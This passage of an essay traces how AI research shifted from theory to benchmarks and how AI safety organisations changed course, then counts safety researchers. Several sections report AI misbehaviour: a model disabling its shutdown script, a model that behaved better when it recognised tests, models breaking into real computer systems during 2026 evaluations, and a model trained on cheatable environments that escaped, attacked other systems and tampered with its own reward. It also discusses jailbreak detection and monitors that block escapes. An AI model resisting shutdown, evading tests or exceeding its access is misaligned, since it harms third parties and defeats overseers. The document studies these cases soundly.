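For about two decades these theories influenced which methods people admired. Support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin, became popular in the mid-1990s because they scored well and came with mathematical guarantees. Pat Langley, the first editor of the main machine learning journal, asked for theoretical and psychological analysis as well as experiments. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data.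 Koch and Peterson write that predictive accuracy counted most, but that peer review and theory ensured that other values still mattered, and that several families of methods were about equally accurate.

### Deep learning after 2012

Neural networks were out of fashion by the early 2000s because they were slow and awkward to train. That changed when Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors, chips designed for video games, could train them far faster, and a group of researchers released ImageNet, a collection of images labelled by hand. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but the network was much larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, compared with about 10,000.

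Learning theory did little to explain this. If a computer stores each of AlexNet's parameters in 32 bits, the number of possible networks is 2 to the power of 1.92 billion. For that number and the same 5 per cent targets, the formula above gives about 27 billion training examples, roughly 20,000 times the 1.3 million images in ImageNet. The theorem is still true, because it gives a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one. Theorists had tighter bounds, but those too were loose for large networks. Researchers also found that making a network bigger often improved its predictions, contrary to Vapnik's emphasis on simplicity.

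In Koch and Peterson's counts, publication on neural networks rises steeply from 2013. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the same shift, also treats 2013 as its first year, and notes that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning that year. Koch and Peterson write that the other methods "effectively faded away", but their estimates show research on them holding roughly level while the field grew, so their share of the field fell. The counts also track methods, so a paper proving a theorem about neural networks adds to the neural network total, and the counts don't measure how much theory the field produced.

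The evidence about standards comes mostly from interviews. Koch and Peterson say that a record score became close to a requirement for publication in the main venues, where theoretical novelty had once been enough. The safest course for a young researcher was then to improve the best existing network slightly. This claim may be too general, since the same venues continued to accept theoretical papers and learning theorists have had their own annual conference, COLT, since 1988. Economic theorists likewise kept their own journals when they became less prominent in the leading ones.

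Companies with large datasets and many computers gained most from the change. Google started a deep learning group in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013. In 2022 the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the "path of least resistance", because it guaranteed at least some improvement, while seeking an intellectual breakthrough did not. The datasets used as tests came from a few institutions. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who had studied some 400 institutions said that about 12 of them had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

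### Researchers in language processing and in two laboratories

Other studies give some check on Koch and Peterson's interviews. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech, who differed in seniority, specialty and type of employer. They also analysed citations, authorship and wording in the field's main archive of papers. The interviewees described patterns that recur in the field, which suggests that some of the enthusiasm for a dominant method may pass, as it did for earlier ones. But they also described unprecedented changes, including in benchmark culture and shared software. Shared software may make a dominant method harder to replace, because anyone who tries something different has to build new tools first.

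Interviews about the past depend on memory, but for *Thinking science with thinking machines* the sociologist Hoffman (2015) watched researchers at work. Between 2004 and 2007 he attended more than 200 meetings at two AI laboratories in one university department in the American Midwest. One, which he calls the Deep Reasoning Group, taught computers to reason by analogy and relied mainly on federal grants. The other, the Clever Minds Lab, worked on information search and had ties to communications and advertising firms.

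Members of the reasoning group and the search laboratory both said that they did "real AI", and each group's definition excluded the other. Donald, a researcher in the reasoning group who had come from industry, told colleagues that their group did science "rather than build applications". Charles, who ran the search laboratory, thought that academic AI became "hallucinatory" once it lost touch with actual users. Donald considered his earlier project on planning for the Air Force to be basic research, but DARPA cancelled it for being too applied. A count of basic and applied projects would therefore depend on whether it used the researchers' labels or the funders'.

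Hoffman's fieldwork also shows that researchers can satisfy a demand for scores without letting it set their agenda. Derek, who led the reasoning group, wrote that "DARPA wants metrics, not adjectives." He agreed to supply numbers but refused to measure anything until the program was running, because an early test could narrow the problem. He then tested the program on a version of an aptitude test for engineers that he had kept unread in a drawer. It got 70 per cent right, but only when people who knew its drawing interface well entered the questions. The group published these modest results in journals it respected and considered the project a success. Both laboratories were still working in the tradition of hand-built knowledge almost twenty years after the speech contests, so benchmarking had not yet eliminated it from universities.

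### The alchemy dispute

By 2017 some machine learning specialists were complaining in public. At NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a test-of-time award for a 2007 paper. In their speech they recalled that the conference's "rigor police" had once kept them honest about what they could prove. They compared deep learning to alchemy, because training a large network had become an art that nobody could properly explain.

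LeCun replied angrily, with the same streetlight joke that Wentworth later used against experimenters in alignment. LeCun aimed it at theorists, who in his view kept to methods they could analyse and ignored better-performing methods because nobody understood them yet.

Either side can use the joke, because whoever tells it assumes they know where the keys are. LeCun had good reason to think he knew, since he wanted systems that recognised images and understood speech, and neural networks scored better at both. In alignment, neither side has a test that would show it is looking in the right place.

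Koch and Peterson read LeCun as questioning whether theory is useful at all, but the passage they quote is milder. In it, he criticises people who reject a method because they do not "(yet)" understand it, which leaves room for theory to catch up. Theory has partly done so. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his philosophical analysis *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He describes work on networks of infinite width, which simplifies the mathematics enough to predict how some training settings should change as a model grows. He also discusses scaling laws, formulas that predict how far a model's errors will fall with more data and computing power, but researchers found those by measurement rather than deriving them from a theory of learning.

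Nguyen thinks the comparison with alchemy needs care, because medicine and neuroscience also rest on incomplete theories and nobody calls them alchemy. He sees a deeper difficulty in deep learning, where researchers often cannot tell whether to investigate a neural network's odd behavior by looking at single units, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data. A biologist, by comparison, can usually say whether a question concerns molecules, cells or whole organisms.

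### The argument in 2026

Nguyen's main distinction is between conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (reliable performance). He argues that symbolic AI was strong on understanding, because anyone could trace what a program did, but performed badly outside narrow settings. Statistical learning had both theory and useful methods. In deep learning, performance has largely replaced understanding, because engineers can improve a score without knowing why a change helped. Nguyen expects alignment to reverse this priority. A benchmark can show what a system does, but alignment also concerns what it must never do, including in untested conditions.

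Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They accept that benchmarks let researchers bypass the question of what intelligence is, but argue that this worked because the tasks had answers that did not depend on the evaluator. Whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact, and the rules of Go are fixed before anyone plays. Whether a system is safe, interpretable or aligned depends on standards that people must deliberate over. If a field optimises a score before agreeing on those standards, it may only move faster towards whichever definition became popular first.

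The contrast is useful but overstated. Word accuracy was also a standard people chose, and researchers knew it left out most of what matters in speech. Some safety questions also have clear answers, such as whether a program deleted a file its user had told it to keep. The argument is strongest for broad properties such as alignment with human values. Researchers already dispute whether safety benchmarks measure what their names suggest.

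Lotfi and colleagues also worry about ideas that score badly at first but turn out to matter later. Neural methods for machine translation existed in 1997, but older statistical methods dominated until computers and datasets had grown enough for the neural ones to outperform them. The mathematics behind the standard way of training neural networks appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors. They admit that such examples are weak evidence because all of these ideas survived, and nobody can list the ideas that were abandoned because of benchmarks. One of their cases is evidence against this worry. A 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones, did not claim to beat existing methods, but the conference still accepted it.

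Defenders of benchmarks can now cite better evidence than the field's success. An essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the usual criticisms but reports that model rankings replicate. The order of models on a small set of tiny images largely matched their order on ImageNet. When researchers retrained the main designs of the period on a deliberately different dataset, the order was again the same, although the accuracy figures changed. The contests therefore measured real differences in quality between methods. The essay expresses less confidence about language models, because nobody outside a company knows what data its model was trained on, and because adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top.

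Some critics of benchmarks also criticise theory. *Position* (2026), a different paper whose title begins with the same word, argues that machine learning should judge research by its ideas. It objects to papers that offer a slightly higher score and to those that offer an intricate theorem about an idealised setting. Ackoff's complaint about operational research was much the same as the second objection.

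### Scores, money and computing power

It is hard to separate the effect of benchmarks on the narrowing from the effects of data, computing power and company funding, because these changed at nearly the same time as the standards for judging research. The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a page on Koch's research, describes the move from peer review to benchmarking as pivotal. Koch and Peterson's own paper is more cautious and also attributes the narrowing to the other three factors.

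Money and evaluation cannot be separated in the 1980s, because researchers got DARPA's grants through its contest. They accepted the contest when they had few other sources of funds. If DARPA had offered it in 1970, when elite laboratories could count on unconditional grants, those laboratories might well have ignored it.

The later narrowing followed the rise, around 2012, of a method that kept improving as people gave it more data and faster chips. Benchmarks made its advantage plain, but they did not produce a monoculture alone, since researchers had competed on them for about 25 years after 1987 while several families of methods flourished. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that many colleagues looked down on neural networks, and that the change might have taken many more years without a striking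 result on a test they all understood. But around 2000, similar tests had favoured support vector machines and helped to push neural networks aside. Benchmarks seem to speed up the move to whichever method currently scores best, which depends heavily on hardware and data.

Koch and Peterson's later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which the networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything else. This is more plausible than influence in only one direction, but harder to test. If it is right, reviewers should have relied more on benchmark scores after 2012 than before. A historian could check reviewers' reports for this, but few from before 2013 are public.

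Koch and Peterson mention two cases outside AI that offer a rough comparison. Structural biologists had long held a contest every other year to predict the shapes of proteins, without their field shrinking to one method. The balance among methods changed when DeepMind entered AlphaFold, a neural network that predicted most shapes well without explaining how proteins fold. In 2017 sociologists ran a similar contest on data about disadvantaged families, but the data were too sparse for machine learning to do well, and no method took over. In both cases, a scored contest had little effect on the range of methods until one of them could exploit large amounts of data.

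Deep learning has also spread where leaderboards matter less. *From inference to prediction* (2026) counts publications and finds that since 2015 papers using deep learning have increased faster than total output in the health, life, physical and social sciences. Papers using logistic and linear regression have stagnated or grown more slowly than their fields. Koch and Peterson predicted that the habits of AI research would spread to other sciences. But few medical researchers or sociologists have to top a leaderboard to publish, so many of them probably adopted deep learning because it was useful and the tools were easy to get.

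The two turning points therefore differ on whether unsettled theory invites applied work. In 1987 the field's foundations were unsettled, and funders' impatience with the disputes helped bring in the contests, but there was no core theory to displace. By 2012 the field had a core theory, learning theory, and its researchers agreed on methods more than the founders of AI ever had. Learning theory lost influence because it could not explain the winning systems. Alignment looks more like AI before 1987, except that nobody has yet proposed a contest whose result both theorists and experimenters would accept.

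## The record of AI safety organisations, 2000 to 2026

Alignment researchers have no scored contest that shows when a line of research has failed, so their organisations have had to judge for themselves. Several have published their reasons for changing research programmes. These statements are good evidence of when the changes happened but weaker evidence of why, because their writers also had to keep the support of donors, recruits or employers. A stated reason deserves more trust if it embarrasses the person who gives it or if outsiders can check it.

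### MIRI's path from theory to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its main activity more often than most AI safety organisations. The table is based on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, except for the aim of the 2017 programme, which comes from a 2018 announcement.

| Period | Main activity | Reason or aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI | The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality |
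| From about 2003 | The alignment problem, then called Friendly AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities | To start fields of inquiry into existential risk and general problem-solving |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations | To work on the theory and give the young alignment field a good start |
| 2017 to 2020 | Engineering-heavy alignment research | To find new foundations for AI systems that people could understand and align |
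| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for better plans, with smaller research programmes | The 2017 programme had "largely failed" |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication, ahead of research | Technical progress was too slow, and the public was more receptive than expected |

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's theoretical agenda in 2014. They asked how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to build a system that lets people correct it. By 2016, machine learning seemed the likely way to build such an agent, and MIRI researchers published a second agenda on aligning machine learning systems.

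Soares's admission of failure in December 2020 concerned the engineering-heavy programme that MIRI began in 2017, not agent foundations. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in that programme to make it their main effort. The agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

By 2023 MIRI's leaders had lost hope in technical work generally. They wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what it needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other researchers were avoiding the core difficulties or assuming them away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Meanwhile, an article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME*'s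 site for a week, and politicians had begun to discuss human extinction.

These reasons combine slow theory, short deadlines and a political opportunity. Outsiders can check whether the opportunity existed, but slow theory is a convenient explanation for people who have not solved a problem, because they can't be blamed if it was too hard for everyone. A commenter on the update thought the evidence that theory was slow was thin, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards.

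In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI called public communication and policy its new top priority, and the agent foundations team left the organisation later that year. By December, MIRI (2024) was describing an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. A member of its communications team told a forum user that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". During the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave the personal view that the theory team had been well worth having because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. The employee was asking for donations at the time, and so had a motive to say this.

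MIRI shifted its support from theorists to policy staff and public communicators, not to experimenters. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment with their present mental abilities, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. That view rules out most experimental alignment research as firmly as agent foundations.

### Alignment as a machine learning problem

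In June 2016, when agent foundations was still MIRI's main activity, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper discussed how accidents could happen in machine learning systems, using a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because that was faster (a harmful side effect). It might earn its reward by switching off its camera so that it saw no mess (reward hacking). Its owner might be unable to check its work often enough (scalable oversight). It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they were unsafe.

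"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) kept the theorists' problem but changed what counted as work on it, by proposing small experiments on each of its five problems that a machine learning student could run. Its example of a cleaning robot that blinds itself so that it sees no mess describes the same failure as a warehouse AI system that tampers with the measure of its own performance. The paper argued that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

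This reasoning fits the idea that researchers adapted to a new object of study. The explanation that the field grew also fits, since most of the six authors were machine learning researchers who had never worked on agent foundations and so had not abandoned it. One of the six, Paul Christiano, later founded the Alignment Research Center to do theory. Researchers had not yet split into separate groups over the choice between theory and experiment.

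Company teams expanded after 2020. Amodei, Olah and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Anthropic teams including those for interpretability, model evaluation and control (preventing damage from a model that may be misaligned). Google DeepMind's teams include a working group on causal incentives, which does mathematical work on agency. Arb Research estimates that safety staff still make up less than 5 per cent of each leading company. Nearly all of these people joined teams that did not exist when MIRI began its theoretical agenda, so the expansion mostly added to the field.

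OpenAI's safety teams have been less stable. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that safety had taken second place to products. In October 2024 the company disbanded a group that advised it on its preparedness for powerful AI, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. The group's head, Miles Brundage, said he wanted to be less biased and would have more impact outside the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a spokesperson in April 2025 as saying that OpenAI had restructured its safety organisation, with one committee,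 the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of all governance and several teams sharing the work of preparing for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI had reason to describe the end of its Superalignment team as a reorganisation, and Leike, who resigned in protest, had reason to describe it as neglect. On either account, the research that lost out was mainly experimental rather than theoretical. The team tested, for example, whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. But the problem it was working on lay years in the future, and commercial pressure of the kind Leike described would threaten any research with a distant payoff, whatever its method.

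### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Philosophers and mathematicians worked there on existential risk, including risk from AI, until it closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The institute attributed the closure to growing administrative difficulties within the faculty.

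That is one side's account of a dispute, but it includes nothing about a lack of results, competition from experimenters or a better use for the money. An ordinary conflict between an unusual institute and its department would explain the 2024 closure as well as the success of empirical research would. A historian counting theoretical groups would record the closure as a loss and might attribute it to empirical research, which had grown quickly in the same years.

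### Google DeepMind gives up on full understanding

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind originally hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, working out from the numbers inside a trained model what procedures it follows. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), one reason people wanted this was to be able to say for sure that a model contained no deception.

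In 2022 Soares thought the field was already aiming too low. He wrote imaginary conversations with the proponents of various alignment plans to explain why he thought most of the plans missed the hard part of the problem. He expected an AI system's abilities to spread suddenly to new areas while its good behaviour failed to follow. In the conversation with Nanda, he welcomed interpretability but said researchers seemed to have chosen achievable targets over an understanding deep enough to reshape an artificial mind. Nanda also gave up the more ambitious target in 2025.

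#### What disappointed

The team's main hope in 2024 was a technique called the sparse autoencoder. At each stage of its work, a neural network represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely matches a recognisable concept, because the network spreads many concepts over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one concept. If x is the list of activations, the standard version computes

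f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where f is the longer list and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from it. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many concepts at once, with λ setting the balance.

The team spent months improving this trade-off, but nobody had a list of the concepts a real model uses, so they could not tell whether a better reconstruction brought them closer to understanding the model. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024. His team then began to ask whether the technique could do anything useful that simpler tools could not.

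In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team reported a test of ways to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get round a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on the activations of a small Google model, Gemma 2, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks. One detector was a linear probe, which multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The others did the same calculation with only one or a few entries from the autoencoder's list. The team expected these to do better on new examples, because a detector limited to a few real concepts should be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data.

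The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new examples. A detector that used one autoencoder entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar kinds of example and clearly worse on new ones. Extra training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, in place of the original activation, x, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent.

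The autoencoder helped the team find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which they then removed. Smith and colleagues point out that removing them may have helped the linear probe in the comparison. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could expose such flaws about as well.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders because other groups had also reported failures; their own experiment alone would not have led them to do so. They kept autoencoders as a tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Newer evidence supports their distrust of the reconstruction score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tests four designs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of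 those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

#### What replaced it

Researchers at Anthropic provided the team's favourite example of a better approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. The researchers took its activations on a prompt that suggested a test, subtracted its activations on a prompt that suggested a real user, and removed this difference from the model's activations as it ran. The rate then rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

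In December 2025 Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues set out their new method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and then a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail. Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity can do so for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and should then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found.

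The team had already worked this way on a model that resisted shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer set to shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions to follow. When they specified that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine the network's internals.

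By mid-2026 the Google DeepMind group was publishing as the Language Model Interpretability team, on interpretability "and adjacent areas".

#### Whether this was displacement

The programme that ended was experimental, so theorists of agency lost no jobs or money. This is still the clearest case in the record of applied standards taking over, because the programme aimed at basic understanding and the new standard comes from a practical task. The change is smaller where the proxy task tests understanding. In one study that Nanda and Engels praise, for example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

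On Stokes's grid, work of that kind stays in Pasteur's quadrant. The subtraction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is nearer to Edison's, since it worked before anyone could fully explain why. Even there, the practical result depends on explaining what was subtracted. The numbers might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests, in which case the researchers would have caused the 8 per cent rather than uncovered it. Nanda and Engels doubt this happened but say researchers must check for it.

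Google DeepMind gives three reasons in its summary of the change. More capable models had let researchers study new questions by experiment, ambitious interpretability had progressed less than the team hoped, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that carry out long tasks. The full post adds that artificial general intelligence may arrive fairly soon. These reasons best support the explanation that the earlier approach failed on its merits, followed roughly by a change in the object of study and then by short deadlines. Failure is also the most believable explanation, because the team published the experiment and admitted that tactical errors had slowed its work on autoencoders.

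Nanda and Engels deny that they had to prove themselves useful to Google. Employees would probably deny it anyway, but there is some independent support for their account. Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, shows that he had moved away from full reverse-engineering months before the announcement. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want to judge interpretability by whether it helps people make decisions outside the field, so the practical standard has supporters beyond Google. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends full understanding as a goal and reports progress towards it. Working for an AI company evidently does not determine a researcher's view, but it may make the pragmatic approach more attractive, because staff have easy access to the newest models.

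Other critics focused on what kind of work the new standard would select for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods will have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so the work that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it explains anything. Smaldino and McElreath simulated the same kind of selection, but for publications rather than scores. A commenter on the original post said that MIRI and Christiano had at least known what they were giving up, and feared that younger researchers would abandon the search for a science of intelligence before learning that it was possible. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. A third quoted Kuhn and suggested that a field acquires its first paradigm by succeeding on a few shared problems.

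Nanda and Engels think curiosity-driven science is more common in interpretability than its value justifies, because researchers find it appealing. Wentworth believes alignment researchers drift the other way, towards problems that give quick results. Both could be right about different groups, but neither offers a count. For 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* replaced its main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that do not. Its *Methodology* page gives shifts in the field as the reason.

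### New support for theory

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leaving OpenAI, and its first major report was on eliciting latent knowledge. ARC soon added a group to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 that group became a separate organisation, METR, which continued the testing while ARC continued its theoretical work. Applied work therefore does not always displace theory, even when companies and governments want it, as they did here.

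The first ILIAD conference, held in Berkeley in 2024, brought together mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists interested in alignment, and a second followed in 2025. Such conferences create few jobs, but they can help form the critical mass that Kitcher's more complicated model requires, and they give theorists reviewers and an audience who do not expect experiments.

Larger sums came from the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute announced in summer 2025. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the fund totalled more than £27 million, had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned a second round for that summer. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment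 research fund*, grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fields funded include economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers.

OpenAI justified its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) grant to independent researchers much as a theorist might have. It said that fundamental breakthroughs could change the alignment problem, so someone should support "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that would matter even if today's methods stopped working. This suggests that company money can support theory as well as draw people away from it. But the grant was small for OpenAI, which had raised $6.6 billion, nearly 900 times as much, in a single round in October 2024, and such grants bring good publicity.

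The fund may not restore what MIRI's theorists lost, because cryptographers and complexity theorists bring mature theory from their own disciplines and may apply it to alignment without taking up MIRI's questions about agents. Pfeffer would have recognised this as an unsettled field importing its ideas. The list of disciplines does not show how many of the 60 projects are theoretical, because economists and cognitive scientists also run experiments.

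### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, after an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests.

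According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, and had resumed most of the paused training by the end of August.

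The same post says that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers who had been training models joined them in working on safeguards and security. The transfers were part of an effort that began in early April, before the July incidents. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams stopped building most new features, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. The effort temporarily took people from products and model development, but nothing in the post suggests that it took them from alignment theory.

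The incidents also led to research into their causes. Anthropic suspected that models learn to behave recklessly when they can earn rewards in training by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The comparison is evidence that cheating in training can cause wider misbehaviour. Anthropic also claims that its earlier quality control is a major reason its public models behave better, but this claim reflects well on the company and is harder to check.

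In a later assessment Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". It responded first with more practical work, including new tests and renewed efforts to repair faulty training environments. An emergency can prompt practical work whatever the state of theory, because a company has to contain misbehaving agents before anyone can explain their behaviour. But it can also lead researchers to a better question, as it did with the 80 environments.

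OpenAI's response was also mainly practical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company introduced a new system for monitoring agents and required engineers to use stricter safeguards when testing models. At the end of September it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face attack.

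OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times, reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. They had been warning colleagues that new model designs might be harder to understand and control. Today's reasoning models write out their thinking in words, and much current safety work, including Google DeepMind's study of shutdown, relies on reading it. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping models open to this kind of monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry. If companies adopt designs that do not reason in readable text, researchers will lose one of the simplest and most successful methods in the pragmatic programme.

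## Headcounts, publication counts and surveys of AI safety researchers

Individual organisations' records show why MIRI or Google DeepMind dropped a programme, but not how many theorists the whole field has gained or lost. Several people have tried to count the field's researchers, papers or projects, and theory is a small part of every count. In the two counts that allow a comparison over time, theory's share of the field fell sharply between 2020 and 2025, while the number of theorists or theoretical papers hardly changed.

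### People

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the technical safety organisations he could find and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, then made what he called an intuitive guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. His first total, in September 2025, was 620 FTEs at 68 active organisations. A reader noticed that he had entered one group twice, and the corrected total is 604 FTEs at 67 organisations.

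McAleese gave each organisation one label for its main kind of research. Four active groups have the label "agent foundations" or "theoretical": Dovetail Research (5 FTEs), ARC (4), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). Together they have 12 FTEs, or 2 per cent of the field. Interpretability groups have 122, and groups that mainly evaluate models have 100. Readers can calculate the same figures for earlier years from the founding and closing dates in his list.

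| Year | All technical FTEs | FTEs at theory groups | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 10 | 18% |
| 2020 | 154 | 12 | 8% |
| 2023 | 522 | 22 | 4% |
| 2025 | 604 | 12 | 2% |

The field nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, but theory had the same number of people at the end as at the start. Theory grew as ARC, Dovetail and Orthogonal opened, then lost 10 FTEs when MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024. To keep its 2020 share of the field, it would have needed about 47 FTEs by 2025, 35 more than it had. Since theory had no net loss of people over the period, this shortfall represents theorists who were never hired.

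The early figures are unreliable because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it has now. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 10 theorists at MIRI in every year from 2000, including the years when its founders were trying to speed up AI. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. If there were 30, and 10 of them were at MIRI, theory's share in 2015 was a third, and it has since fallen further than the table suggests.

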